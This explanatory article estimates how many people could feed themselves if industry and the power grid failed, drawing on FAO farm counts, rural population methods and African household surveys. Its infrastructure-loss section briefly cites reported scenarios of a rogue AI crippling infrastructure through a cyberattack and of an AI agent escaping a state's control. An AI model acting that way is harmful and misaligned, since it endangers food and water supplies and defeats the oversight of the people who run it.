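# How Many People Could Feed Themselves Without Industrial Inputs or Grid Power

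## What it means to feed oneself without industry or the grid

Modern farming depends on industrial inputs: synthetic fertilizer, pesticides, commercial seed, fuel, machinery and veterinary drugs. These come from factories and refineries, which need electricity. Before the twentieth century, most people had to work the land so that everyone could eat. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) describes how machinery, fertilizer and pesticides then let the population grow while a shrinking share of it farmed. But some people still grow, herd, catch or gather most of what they eat, with little fertilizer or fuel and no electricity. Their number, and whether they could continue if industry stopped, matter for famine planning and for arguments about who would survive a global catastrophe.

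Nobody publishes a count of the people who could feed themselves without industrial inputs or grid power. The closest substitute is the agricultural census, which 124 countries held in the last ten-year round, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO, 2026). FAO's *World Programme for the Census of Agriculture 2030* (2025), the draft guidelines for 2026 to 2035, lists 27 essential items that every country should collect. Census takers record a farm's area, crops, animals, and use of fertilizer, pesticides and machines. The size of the harvest and the source of the seed are optional items. FAO has dropped an older theme on household food security, partly because other surveys cover it and partly because it concerns all households, not just farming ones.

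One essential item, the farm's "main purpose of production", does not show whether a family feeds itself. It is recorded as either own consumption or sale, whichever is worth more money. A family that grows all the maize it needs, but also sells coffee worth more than the maize, is recorded as producing for sale. A family that eats its whole harvest is recorded as producing for its own consumption, even if the harvest lasts only five months.

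Labour statistics are also a poor measure of how many people feed themselves. FAO puts employment in agriculture, forestry and fishing at 916 million people in 2023, or 26.1 percent of all employment. That figure includes wage workers on mechanised estates but may leave out subsistence farmers. Gaddis and colleagues explain that since 2013 labour statisticians have defined employment as work for pay or profit, which excludes growing crops mainly for one's own family.

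The same change put people who produce food for their own use in a separate category. Mexico Business News' *ILO Data Highlights Role of Non-Market Food Producers* (2025) reports the International Labour Organization's finding that 26 percent of working-age people across 35 countries do such work, and that more than half do in Malawi, Nepal, Vietnam and Niue. The near match with FAO's 26.1 percent is a coincidence. The threshold for being counted is low, though. Under the guidance in the US Census Bureau's *Measuring Participation in Own Use Production*, a child can count as taking part after working one hour on the family plot in the past week. World Bank researchers add that surveys have trouble with farms that grow some crops to sell and others to eat.

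### Infrastructure loss

Infrastructure loss means that most of the world loses electricity, and the industry that needs it, for a year or more. Moersdorf and colleagues name four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, whose electromagnetic pulse wrecks electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic so deadly that workers stay away from power plants. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a deliberate attack, in which a rogue AI cripples infrastructure with a massive cyberattack. In Axios' *The Big One* (2026), Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, raises the possibility of an accident, in which a state has already broken into systems that food and water supplies depend on and then loses control of an AI agent.

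Nothing close to this has happened. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers a blackout of about a week for 100 million people, and puts it at about 10,000 times the size of any grid cyberattack on record. A year without power for most of the world's eight billion people would be a few thousand times larger again, measured in person-weeks. The duration is less far-fetched than the number of people affected, because large power transformers are often custom-built, and Moersdorf and colleagues report that they take 12 to 24 months to produce even with industry running.

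The inputs would run out at different times. In the scenario of Moersdorf and colleagues, electric irrigation pumps and fertilizer factories stop at once, but leftover fertilizer covers roughly a tenth of normal use in the first year. They found no data on pesticide stocks and assumed the same fraction. Diesel lasts longest. They estimate world stocks at 147 million tonnes of oil equivalent, while farms need 111 million tonnes of oil products a year, so tractors could run for about a year if farms got the diesel and essential transport used petrol instead. From the second year none of these inputs are left, and the modelled yields of the four main crops are 35 to 48 percent below today's. This timetable is probably optimistic, since it assumes that trucks keep delivering fuel and fertilizer to farms after the grid fails.

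### Three questions that sound alike

Household surveys of present harvests can show who feeds themselves now in the places they cover. In *Small farms and development in sub-Saharan Africa*, Giller, Delaune and colleagues (2021) examined farm households at six sites and found that the share growing enough food ranged from about a tenth in northern Ghana to 97 percent in the cotton-growing region of southern Mali. Those harvests include the effect of any fertilizer and seed the families bought.

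How many people the same land could feed after the inputs stop depends on soil, labour and technique. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* is optimistic, concluding that methods such as planting legumes, which fix nitrogen in the soil, could feed everyone. Adding crop residues, fish from wind-powered ships and newly planted land could feed everyone several times over. The paper estimates what the world could produce, but leaves open whether a grain surplus in one country would reach a city in another.

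Who would survive the change depends on how long the failure lasts and whether people share, steal or hoard food. Famines often happen where food exists but the hungry cannot get it. *How catastrophes impact access to food*, from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a research group on feeding people after catastrophes, makes this point about disasters generally. *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models five linked infrastructures, with Venezuela's 2019 blackouts as a case study. It finds that a cyberattack on the US grid could badly disrupt the food supply without causing famine if food were distributed fairly, but that a year-long recovery from an electromagnetic pulse could bring widespread famine.

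Much of this modelling comes from a small group of researchers. Four of the five people who wrote the crop-yield study work with ALLFED, and two of them also co-wrote the blackout study, so agreement between the papers is weaker evidence than it would be if independent groups had written them.

People who treat the three questions as one can overestimate or underestimate the number of survivors. Counting today's subsistence farmers as survivors assumes that their harvests hold up and that nobody takes their food, while counting everyone else as dead ignores what the land could still yield and what neighbours might share. The distinction also matters in the debate about AI. A RAND Corporation scientist writing in Scientific American started from the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for AI to wipe out. Counting the people who feed themselves today cannot settle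 that hypothesis, because it is about who would survive.

### What a household would need

To carry on by itself through infrastructure loss, a household has to pass four tests, all of them at once:

1. **Enough food energy from its own output.** Giller and colleagues convert everything a farm produces into kilocalories and compare it with a need of 2,500 a day for an adult man, with other members counted as fractions of one. A household that reaches the line has food self-sufficiency, even if it sells part of the harvest.
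2. **Production that continues without bought inputs.** The harvest has to stay above the line with no fertilizer, pesticide or fuel from outside, and no power for pumps.
3. **Safe enough water without power.** Bad water can kill within days, long before a poor harvest does. Abdelkhaliq and colleagues (2016), in *Non food needs if industry is disabled*, put water and sanitation on a list with shelter, clothing, medicine and transport, and judged that the world could meet these needs for nearly everyone in the short and medium term. Whether a particular village could is another matter.
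4. **Seed and tools for the next season.** The seed can be saved seed, which farmers keep from their own harvest or get from neighbours, but it has to exist and it has to grow.

An invented family of six in central Malawi needs as much food as 4.5 adult men. They have no electricity, and they draw water from a borehole with a hand pump. They use hoes to work 0.8 hectares of maize, twice the median cultivated area in the survey Giller and colleagues used there. Each year they buy hybrid seed and two 50-kilogram bags of urea, a nitrogen fertilizer, and they harvest 1,500 kilograms per hectare. They are good farmers by the standards of the six African sites, where maize yields ranged from 200 to 1,100 kilograms per hectare and the best farmers' yields from 1,100 to 2,650.

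Their 1,200 kilograms of maize contain about 4.3 million kilocalories, or 2,630 a day for each adult man's share. They pass the first test by a small margin, and they pass the third for as long as the hand pump's parts last.

If they lost the urea and the new seed and their yield fell to 900 kilograms per hectare, they would harvest 720 kilograms. That is about 1,580 kilocalories per person a day, under two-thirds of what they need, so they would fail the second test. They would half pass the fourth, because they own their hoes but have no seed fit for replanting (grain from a hybrid crop usually gives a weaker crop when resown).

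The family would hardly notice the blackout itself. If the power failed just after they had spread their urea, that year's maize harvest would be normal. If world stocks were then rationed evenly, they would have about ten kilograms of fertilizer the next season instead of a hundred, and none the season after. A census taker visiting in a normal year would correctly record that they produced mainly for their own consumption and used fertilizer, but neither entry would show how much their harvest depended on the fertilizer.

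### Dependence as a scale

Most households sit somewhere between full independence and full reliance on industry. Four cases mark out the range.

| Food producer | What industry supplies | What happens to the food when industry stops |
|---|---|---|
| Forager in an uncontacted people, an Indigenous group that avoids sustained contact with outsiders | Nothing, or a few scavenged metal tools | Hunting, gathering and fishing go on |
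| Hoe farmer with saved seed | Hoe blades, salt, some medicine | Harvests go on while the tools wear out over years |
| The invented Malawian family | Urea and hybrid seed | Harvests fall by about 40 percent once stocks are gone |
| Small rice farmer with an electric pump and urea | Irrigation water, fertilizer, often pesticides | A dry-season crop can fail within weeks, and the rain-fed crop shrinks |

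Where a producer belongs depends on how much of the harvest relies on an input and how soon that input would be lost. A steel hoe is as much an industrial product as urea, but it lasts for years, and a village smith can make another from scrap. An electric pump is useless from the first hour without power. A rice farmer who relies on one therefore has far less time to adjust than a farmer with a hoe, who could trade or learn to do without. In modelling by Moersdorf and colleagues, nearly all of the loss in rice comes in the first year, while soybean yields hold up fairly well until the second.

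Depending little on industry or the grid does not guarantee enough to eat. The hoe farmer may use nothing from a factory and still go hungry every year before the harvest, while the rice farmer may have grain to sell in every normal year. At the central Malawi site, the median household produced 1,142 kilocalories a day per adult male equivalent, less than half the requirement, even with whatever inputs it now uses.

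### Four words that mislead

Nobody counts self-sufficient households, and of the groups that statisticians do count, the rural population is the least precise substitute. It includes teachers, shopkeepers and landless labourers, and many farmers are net food buyers, meaning that they buy more food, by value, than they sell. Giller and colleagues take it as given that many farming households in sub-Saharan Africa consume more food than they produce.

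Poverty, measured by cash income, is also an unreliable guide to whether households can feed themselves, as the two West African sites show. In northern Ghana, only 1 percent of households had incomes above the poverty line of $1.90 a day, and about a tenth grew enough food. In southern Mali, 97 percent grew enough, though only 22 percent were above the line.

The term "smallholder" is hard to define. A common limit is 2 hectares, but a 4-hectare dryland farm can be small in every economic sense, and a farm of nearly 2 hectares counts as large in a crowded, well-watered district. FAO more carefully defines small-scale food producers as those in the bottom 40 percent of their country for land, for livestock and for farm revenue. It intends this definition only for computing two indicators of progress towards the UN's development goals. Because the measure is relative, it can include farms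 in rich countries that run entirely on diesel and bought seed.

Even an off-grid farmer can depend on industry, irrigating with a diesel pump and fertilizing the crop with urea from a factory a thousand kilometres away. The invented Malawian family is rural, poor, off-grid and on a small farm, and it would be short of food by the second harvest. A household with a grid connection might lose little besides electric lighting if it had a hand-dug well, enough land and a store of its own seed.

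## How many people live on small farms

Estimates of how many people live by small-scale farming start from counts of farms. FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) puts the world total at just over 571 million. About 85 percent of these are small farms (under 2 hectares), with an average size of about half a hectare, less than a football pitch. Together, small farms occupy 9 percent of the world's farmland. This share is so low partly because farmland includes pasture. Some 290,000 farms of more than 1,000 hectares, covering vast areas of Australia, Russia and the Americas, occupy more than half of all farmland.

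India has 29.4 percent of the world's farms and China 26.2 percent. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15.5 percent, the rest of eastern and south-eastern Asia 10.4 percent, and the rest of southern Asia 7.7 percent. About a tenth are elsewhere.

### How FAO reaches 571 million

FAO's researchers took each country's latest agricultural census or national survey, dated between 2006 and 2023. Countries report farm sizes in different brackets, so the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each country's figures and used it to estimate the number of farms in a common set of brackets. This gave 582 million farms, of which 496 million, or 85 percent, were under 2 hectares. They then projected each country's total to 2025, allowing for changes in income, land and population, which gave 571 million farms. They could not project farm sizes in the same way, so the 85 percent describes the census years and may be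 out of date where farms are merging quickly.

Some of FAO's projections for 2025 differ widely from the reported counts they started from. China reported 209.5 million farms in 2016, but its projection is 149.5 million. India's number rises from 146.0 million to 167.7 million. Nigeria reported 40.2 million farms in 2022, but its projection is 17.4 million, and it is very unlikely that the country lost more than half its farms in three years. Using the reported counts for these three countries would raise the world total by about 61 million farms.

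The total also covers only 131 countries and territories. FAO's country list has no entry for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan, Madagascar, Angola or Afghanistan, which together have more than 250 million people. New data arrive slowly, and after its 2025 update, FAO's public census database (2025) held results from the latest ten-year round for only 66 countries.

Two earlier totals are still in use. Diao, Reardon and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by the economist Sarah Lowder and others, which counted 570 million farms in 167 countries, 475 million of them under 2 hectares. Lowder, Sánchez and Bertini (2021), in *Which farms feed the world and has farmland become more concentrated?*, raised the total to 608 million after adding countries and newer censuses. The 2025 figure is close to the 2016 one, but the three totals cover different countries and years, so they do not show whether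 the number of farms is rising or falling. FAO expects the number to halve by 2100, with growth in sub-Saharan Africa before then. Pro Farmer's *Farms Consolidating Globally* reports a similar projection by the researcher Zia Mehrabi, a fall from 616 million farms in 2020 to 272 million in 2100.

### From farms to people

Researchers usually estimate how many people live on small farms by multiplying the number of farms by household size. Four people on each of 500 million small farms makes two billion, a figure that appears in many development reports. Diao and colleagues write that two to three billion rural people depend primarily on small farms for their livelihoods. Three billion is hard to reach by multiplication. If 85 percent of the farms in FAO's 2025 total are small, there are about 487 million small farms, and each would need more than six people, well above the usual household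 size in China or India.

The calculation below uses a different household size for each region. These sizes are assumptions near typical rural averages. The calculation also divides the small farms among the regions in the same proportions as all farms.

| Region | Small farms (millions) | Assumed people per farm | People (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 143 | 4.5 | 644 |
| China | 128 | 3 | 384 |
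| Sub-Saharan Africa | 75 | 5.5 | 413 |
| Eastern and south-eastern Asia without China | 51 | 4 | 204 |
| Southern Asia without India | 37 | 5.5 | 204 |
| Everywhere else | 53 | 3.5 | 186 |
| World | 487 | 4.2 | 2,035 |

The common figure of two billion is therefore a reasonable estimate of the number of people who live on small farms in the countries that FAO covers. Household size affects the estimate most, since half a person more or less per farm changes the total by about 240 million. Using China's 2016 count instead of the projection would add about 150 million people, though many of them have probably moved to cities since then. If half the people in the five missing countries live on small farms, they would add about 140 million more. Combining all the low values and all the high values gives a range of about 1.8 to 2.6 billion.

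Census counts of farms can be too high, as in Nigeria. The country reported 40.2 million farms, which at 5.5 people per farm would house 221 million people, nearly its whole population. Presumably the census takers listed several members of the same household as separate farmers. FAO's projection implies 96 million people, which is more plausible.

The total also depends on what counts as a farm. FAO counts 17 million farms in Russia, but the median one in the last census was a tenth of a hectare. Most of these must be household plots, gardens or small fields whose owners live mainly from something else. Raising the size limit from 2 hectares to 5 would add about 57 million farms and roughly 240 million people. Raising the limit and assuming larger households could together bring the total close to three billion. So could a broader definition of dependence, since a landless labourer or a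 village miller may depend on small farms without living on one.

### Rural population as a check

Two billion people is about a quarter of humanity. Few farming families live in cities, so the rural population should set a ceiling on the number of people on small farms, but there are two very different figures for it. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (UN DESA, 2025) classifies only 19 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people as rural, with 36 percent in towns and 45 percent in cities, using a harmonized method that the United Nations adopted for its main estimates in 2025. Under countries' own definitions, 42 percent are rural.

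The rural population is about 1.6 billion or 3.4 billion, depending on the method. The first figure, from UN DESA's harmonized method, is smaller than the estimate of people on small farms. Both can be right because the method can count people on small farms as living in "towns and semi-dense areas" instead of rural ones. It divides each country into squares of one kilometre. A city is a cluster of squares with at least 1,500 people each and 50,000 in total. A cluster in the "towns and semi-dense areas" category needs only 300 people per square kilometre and 5,000 in total. Everything else is rural.

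Areas of small farms can easily have more than 300 people per square kilometre. A square kilometre (100 hectares) has room for about 190 farms of the average small size, which would house about 800 people at 4.2 per farm. Even if roads, woods and water took up half the land, 400 people would remain. Thirteen adjoining squares at that density would have enough people to count as a town. UN DESA finds that the harmonized and national figures differ most in central and southern Asia and in sub-Saharan Africa, where governments class many of these settlements as rural. India and China together have more than 1.2 billion people in the middle category.

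So the 19 percent is not an upper limit on the farming population. If the estimate of two billion is right, at least 400 million people on small farms live in places that the UN method classes as towns or cities. The 42 percent is a better limit, and the harmonized data partly support it. UN DESA also reports that 58 percent of people live in cities and dense towns, which leaves 42 percent in rural areas and the less densely populated parts of the middle category. People on small farms would then make up about 60 percent of that 42 percent, which is plausible.

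### Do the maps miss half of rural people?

The harmonized method needs a map of where people live, and researchers disagree about how accurate such maps are. Map makers distribute census totals over a grid of small squares, often using satellite images of buildings and other clues. Láng-Ritter, Keskinen and Tenkanen (2025), in *Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population*, tested five of these maps against counts of people moved to make way for dams.

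When a reservoir floods a valley, everyone living there has to leave, and national dam authorities report how many people were displaced. Láng-Ritter and colleagues matched such reports to satellite outlines of 307 reservoirs in 35 countries; 203 of the reservoirs are in China. For each reservoir, they used a population map from five to nine years before the dam was completed to add up the people inside the outline. They raised the result by 23 percent because the outlines tend to be smaller than the full reservoirs.

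All five maps showed far too few people. The shortfall ranged from 53 percent for WorldPop, from the University of Southampton, to 84 percent for GHS-POP, from the European Commission. The other three fell short by 65 to 68 percent. Leaving out the Chinese reservoirs made little difference. Since every map starts from censuses, Láng-Ritter and colleagues suspect that the censuses miss many rural people, and they ask whether the UN's total for world population is too low.

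The map makers replied in a preprint, *Reply to: Global gridded population datasets systematically underrepresent rural population* (Uhl and colleagues, 2026), arguing that the dam study tested the maps in the one kind of place where they were bound to fail. The maps use a fixed outline of the world's lakes and reservoirs and put nobody where there is water today. A map for 2000 therefore shows nobody in a valley that a dam flooded in 2008, even though people still lived there in 2000. The census total usually goes to neighbouring squares instead, so the missing villagers are still counted a short distance away. WorldPop adds that the differences between datasets largely disappear when the comparison extends five kilometres beyond the reservoirs, and estimates that such errors affect 1.2 to 1.9 percent of the world's rural people.

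The map makers have the better argument on the main claim, because the shortfalls cannot apply to the countryside in general. If the UN's 1.6 billion rural people were only 16 percent of the true number, as the GHS-POP result would imply, there would be more than nine billion rural people, which exceeds the world's population. Láng-Ritter and colleagues acknowledge that their 307 areas are not a representative sample and that their data stop in 2010. WorldPop's shortfall had already shrunk from about 80 percent for 2000 to 32 percent for 2010.

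However, the reply does not settle whether censuses miss rural people. If enumerators never reached a village, its people are missing from every map, and widening the search by five kilometres will not find them. Láng-Ritter and colleagues mention that Paraguay's 2012 census may have missed a quarter of the population, but nobody knows how common such gaps are.

The UN's method relies on GHS-WUP-POP, a population grid from the same European Commission project as GHS-POP, the disputed map that did worst in the dam study. UN DESA calls the claim of a large rural undercount "completely unfounded", but its reply is not independent, because the Commission's research centre prepared the UN's data and its staff contributed to the reply. If the grid did put too many people in towns, the 19 percent would be too low, but the 42 percent and the farm counts would not change, because they come from censuses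 and surveys rather than maps. An incomplete census could make all three figures too low.

### How much of the world's food small farms grow

Estimates of small farms' share of the world's food range from 16 to 70 percent, but they measure different things. FAO's 2025 report gives the lowest figure. Ricciardi, Ramankutty and colleagues estimated roughly 30 percent in *How much of the world's food do smallholders produce?* (2018), and Lowder and colleagues estimated about 35 percent in 2021. The highest figure comes from *Small-Scale Farmers and Peasants Still Feed the World* by ETC Group, a campaigning organisation that defends peasant farming.

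| Estimate | What it measures | Coverage | Small farms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAO | Dietary energy in harvested crops | 77 countries with 54 percent of world cropland, without China | 16 percent |
| Ricciardi and colleagues | Dietary energy in harvested crops | 55 countries with about half of world farm output, without China | 28 to 31 percent |
| Lowder and colleagues | Money value of food | Worldwide | About 35 percent |
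| ETC Group | People fed mainly by small producers of all kinds | Worldwide | 70 percent |

The first three use the 2-hectare limit. Ricciardi and colleagues also estimate that small farms supply 30 to 34 percent of food, which is higher than their share of crops because larger farms grow more animal feed and fuel. Lowder and colleagues assumed, as ETC Group points out, that small farms with a tenth of a country's farmland produce a tenth of its food by value. They did not measure harvests by farm size. This assumption understates small farms' output wherever they get higher yields per hectare than larger farms.

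In its 2009 version, ETC Group's 70 percent combined 50 percent of food supplied by small farmers with 20 percent from fishing, hunting, gathering and city gardens. The figure is not a share of production, and farmers with well over 2 hectares can count as small. Later writers often repeated it as if it measured small farms' harvests. Our World in Data's *Smallholders produce one-third of the world’s food* (2021) attributes part of the confusion to mixing up small farms with family farms, which produce about 80 percent of the world's food but can be any size.

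ETC Group is right that harvests are a poor guide to who feeds people. It cites research finding that 89 percent of the crop calories grown in India went to feeding people, but only 27 percent of those grown in the United States. *Small farms contribute a third of the food consumed in high-income nations* (2026) measures consumption directly by combining farm and trade data for 198 countries. It found that farms of up to 20 hectares supply on average 44.2 percent of the food people consume in countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 31.1 percent inside it. Even with that generous size limit, small farms supply far less than 70 percent, and wild food and city gardens would have to supply a great deal to make up the difference.

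FAO presents 16 percent as a global figure, but the 77 countries in its crop sample do not include China, which has a quarter of the world's farms, nearly all of them small. The sample also omits Indonesia, Bangladesh and Russia. Its only countries in eastern and south-eastern Asia are Cambodia, Mongolia and Vietnam.

A rough correction shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the sample countries grow 54 percent of the world's crop energy, in line with their cropland, and that China grows 15 percent. ETC Group cites an FAO figure of 80 percent for small producers' share of China's food. Small farms' share for the sample and China together is then:

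(54 × 16 + 15 × 80) ÷ (54 + 15) ≈ 30 percent

The same correction would raise the estimate by Ricciardi and colleagues to about 41 percent. Neither sample includes China, so its absence does not explain why FAO's figure is so much lower. FAO attributes the drop to wider coverage and better methods, but the choice of countries has a large effect. ETC Group notes that when Ricciardi and colleagues applied their method to an earlier set of mostly poorer countries, farms under 5 hectares produced 76 percent of the food. FAO finds that farms under 2 hectares produce nearly 60 percent of the food in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. For the world as a whole, about a third is still a more reasonable figure than a sixth.

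A quarter of humanity lives on small farms. If these farms grow 16 percent of crop energy, they produce about two-thirds of the world average for each person living on them (16 ÷ 25 = 0.64). Leaving China out of the population as well barely changes this, because people on small farms are still about a quarter of the population outside China. If the share is 30 percent, small farms produce 1.2 times the average per person.

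Neither ratio shows that these families grow enough to eat. The world average includes maize for cattle and ethanol, so a household can fall below it and still have plenty of food. An average above it could come from good harvests in China while many African families run short. The total includes both two-hectare rice farms and tenth-of-a-hectare maize plots, and only household surveys can separate them.

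## How many farm households grow enough for themselves

The test of food self-sufficiency that Giller and colleagues use comes down to one formula:

food energy per adult man per day = energy in everything the farm produces in a year ÷ (365 × household size in adult male equivalents)

The result has to reach 2,500 kilocalories. Animal products count as well as crops.

An invented family in western Kenya farms one hectare. The father counts as 1, the mother as 0.8 and the three children as 1.8 together, which makes 3.6. Their output for the year is:

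| Product | Amount | Energy (kilocalories) |
|---|---|---|
| Maize | 800 kg | 2,880,000 |
| Beans | 100 kg | 340,000 |
| Milk | 200 litres | 130,000 |
| Total | | 3,350,000 |

3,350,000 ÷ (365 × 3.6) ≈ 2,550 kilocalories a day

They pass by 2 percent, but in practice they would probably fall short because the formula counts the whole harvest as food. If they kept 20 kilograms of maize for seed and lost another 40 to weevils, they would have about 2,385 kilocalories.

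After the harvest the family sells 200 kilograms of maize to pay school fees, and during the year the father earns 100 dollars as a labourer. The sale and the wages don't change the formula's result, but they would affect the family's score in other surveys.

### What surveys in Africa found

The largest surveys pool data from many research projects. *Drivers of household food availability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Frelat, Lopez-Ridaura and colleagues, 2016) combined data from six projects covering 13,567 farm households at 93 sites in 17 countries. Its main measure, food availability, adds the food a family eats from its own farm to the staple food it could buy with all its income. If maize costs 25 cents a kilogram, the Kenyan family could buy 600 kilograms with its income from wages and maize sales, which raises its score to about 3,650 kilocalories. By this measure, 63 percent of households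 reached 2,500 kilocalories, but only slightly more than 20 percent met the requirement with the crops they ate from their own fields.

*Agricultural diversification as an important strategy for achieving food security in Africa* (Waha, van Wijk and colleagues, 2018) extended the data to 28,361 households in 18 countries. The researchers excluded bought food and everything the farm sold, and found that only 12 to 27 percent of households met their energy needs. Like Giller and colleagues, they call their measure food self-sufficiency, but theirs is stricter, because a family that grows plenty of food can fall short if it sells half the harvest. Almost two-thirds of the households come from the surveys that Frelat and colleagues used, so the similar results are not independent confirmation.

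| Measure | What it counts | The Kenyan family (kilocalories a day) | Households that reach the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own crops eaten (Frelat and colleagues) | Crops the family grows and eats | 1,900 | Slightly over 20 percent |
| Own produce kept (Waha and colleagues) | Everything the farm produces and does not sell | 2,000 | 12 to 27 percent |
| Food self-sufficiency (Giller and colleagues) | Everything the farm produces | 2,550 | About 10 to 97 percent, depending on the site |
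| Food availability (Frelat and colleagues) | Own food eaten, plus what all income could buy | 3,650 | 63 percent |

The formula of Giller and colleagues is the most useful for infrastructure loss, since a family that could no longer trade could eat the maize it now sells but could not buy food with its wages. Their study is much smaller, with 873 households at six sites. Its abstract gives a range of only 42 to 53 percent for the sites in Ethiopia, Tanzania, Ghana and Malawi. This is most likely the share of households that would grow enough if farmers closed their yield gaps, the difference between their present harvests and what the same land could produce with good farming. It cannot be the share that grow enough now in northern Ghana, where only about a tenth do. If this reading is right, about half the households at these sites would fall short even with much better harvests, because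 they have too little land.

The data of Frelat and colleagues allow a rough estimate for a wider area. The median household ate about 1,500 kilocalories a day per adult man from its own crops. Median food availability was about 4,000, and sales of food crops made up roughly a fifth of that, or 800 kilocalories. The crops eaten and sold together come to 2,300, a little below the requirement. Adding medians to averages is crude, and the projects did not choose their sites to represent the continent. Still, the result suggests somewhat fewer than half of African farm households, perhaps 40 percent, grow enough for themselves. The true share should lie between the 20 percent who already live on their own crops and the 63 percent who reach the requirement when all their income is counted.

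### What families eat from their own fields

A family can grow enough and still eat a lot of bought food. In *Rural food security, subsistence agriculture, and seasonality* (2017), Sibhatu and Qaim used a national survey of what 10,322 rural Ethiopian households ate, with interviews in every month from July 2010 to June 2011. The households produced 58 percent of their calories themselves and bought the other 42 percent, about half of it with money from outside their farms. They also bought most of the variety in their diet, including all their oil, sugar and spices.

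The share of calories that families get from home-grown food falls in the lean season, the months before a harvest when food from the last one runs low. Most of Ethiopia harvests between September and November, and the lean season lasts from April to August. Home-grown food supplied 65 percent of calories in December but only 44 percent in June. Families bought more food as their stores ran down, so even in July, the worst month, total consumption was 2,350 kilocalories a person a day, only 8 percent below the year's average. If they could not buy any, they would have to ration the harvest from the start. They would still have time to do that if trade failed in December, but by June their stores would be nearly empty, with three months to wait until the next harvest.

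Households that ate less than 1,500 kilocalories a person produced a smaller share of their own food than better-fed households did. Sibhatu and Qaim suspect that these families have the smallest farms, but the survey did not record farm size.

Nnaji, Alia and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure for home-grown food in *Harmonized food consumption dataset by food category and acquisition source*, which standardizes 36 national surveys from 16 African countries, held between 2008 and 2021. On average, own production made up 20 percent of the value of food, purchases 75 percent and gifts 5 percent.

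Part of the difference from Ethiopia's 58 percent comes from measuring food by its monetary value instead of its calories. Families mostly grow cereals, which are cheap per calorie, and buy more expensive foods such as oil and meat. If we assume for illustration that bought food costs twice as much per calorie, 58 percent of calories is only 41 percent of value. Nnaji and colleagues also include people in towns, who grow little. When Sibhatu and Qaim added urban households to their Ethiopian data, the home-grown share of calories fell from 58 to 46 percent, or 30 percent of value under the same assumption. The remaining gap probably reflects differences between countries, since East Africans get more of their food from their own farms than other Africans do. The 20 percent figure describes African food spending reasonably well, but it greatly understates the share of their calories that farm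 families grow.

### Why most rural households buy food

Most rural households in poor countries are net food buyers. *Smallholder market participation* (Barrett 2008) reviewed surveys of staple grains in eastern and southern Africa. In the surveys that compared sales with purchases, only 22 to 45 percent of households were net sellers of the crop studied, with the highest share in Zimbabwe in the mid-1980s. Few families avoid the market altogether. In Madagascar in 2001, 7.5 percent of farms neither bought nor sold. Frelat and colleagues found that 83 percent of the households they studied sold crops, many before covering their own needs, and that 4 percent sold no crops or animal products.

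The most common reason for buying food is a shortage of land. In Barrett's data on rice farmers in Madagascar in 1990, households with the least land almost always bought rice. Fewer than a fifth of households in the bottom third by land sold any, compared with more than half in the top quarter. The chance that a household neither bought nor sold rice rose with its land up to the middle of the range and then levelled off. The poorest families therefore generally have too little land to stay out of the market.

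Some farmers also become net buyers because of when they sell. The Kenyan family sells maize just after the harvest, when everyone is selling, and earns 40 dollars at 20 cents a kilogram. A few months later it spends about 55 dollars, at 30 cents a kilogram, on the roughly 180 kilograms it needs to meet its energy requirement. It grew enough food for the year, but it is a net food buyer because it spent more on maize than it earned. In western Kenya, one study in Barrett's review found that nearly 30 percent of households were net sellers of maize at harvest, and that 62 percent of those sellers were net buyers a few months later. Barrett explains that such families often have no access to credit or savings accounts, so they sell grain when they need cash.

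Other rural households hardly farm at all. Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik (2008), in *Are Low Food Prices Pro-Poor?*, compared surveys from nine low-income countries, three each in Africa, Asia and Latin America. On average, 32 percent of rural households, and 31 percent of poor rural households, were net sellers of the main staple crops. About half of rural net-buying households had a head who worked mainly in agriculture, compared with 88 percent of net-selling households. The net buyers got 24 percent of their income from wages, three times the share among net sellers.

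Cash crops such as coffee and cotton brought in only 4.5 percent of the income of rural net food buyers on average, and about 12 percent in Ethiopia, the highest share among the nine countries. They can matter much more in a particular district, but most net buyers pay for their food by other means.

### How much do net buyers depend on the market?

Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik found that about half of all net food buyers were "marginal", meaning that their net purchases of staples were less than 10 percent of their total spending. A marginal buyer may still grow little or none of its own food, because a rich household can buy all its rice with a small part of its budget. In urban Bolivia, 95 percent of households were marginal buyers, although only 5 percent grew any staple crops.

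The result also depends on which foods are included. Counting all foods instead of just staples lowers the proportion of households that were marginal buyers from 41 to 7 percent. Aksoy and Isik-Dikmelik consider the all-food figures less reliable because the surveys recorded purchases in more detail than sales. Their list of staples also has gaps. For Ethiopia it includes only wheat and maize, so a family that grew plenty of teff or sorghum and bought a little wheat would count as a net buyer.

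Many net buyers buy food by choice, which is a stronger reason to doubt that they are helpless. Barrett compares the market to a farming technique, since a family can get maize by growing it or by growing coffee and trading the coffee for maize. If coffee brings more maize per hectare, buying maize is the sensible choice and is little evidence of what the land could produce. Households also switch between net buying and net selling, as 21 percent of all households in Vietnam did from 1993 to 1998. Farmers may also grow more when food becomes expensive. *Higher food prices can reduce poverty and stimulate growth in food production* describes a model of rural India in which higher prices lead farmers to produce more food and hire more workers, which raises the wages of people who do not farm.

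How far this argument goes depends on how much land a family has. Frelat and colleagues estimate that in crowded areas with good access to markets, a household of 4.4 adult male equivalents needs only about 0.4 hectares to obtain enough food. It can manage on so little because it sells valuable crops and buys grain. To live on maize alone, it would need about 1,115 kilograms a year:

4.4 × 365 × 2,500 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 1,115

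On 0.4 hectares, that means nearly 2,800 kilograms per hectare, more than even the best farmers harvested at the sites Giller and colleagues studied. A good farmer in an area with two rainy seasons could reach this with two harvests of 1,400 kilograms per hectare, though it would be difficult. The median household in the survey by Frelat and colleagues had 1.33 hectares of cropland and would need only about 840 kilograms per hectare, within the range of ordinary African yields.

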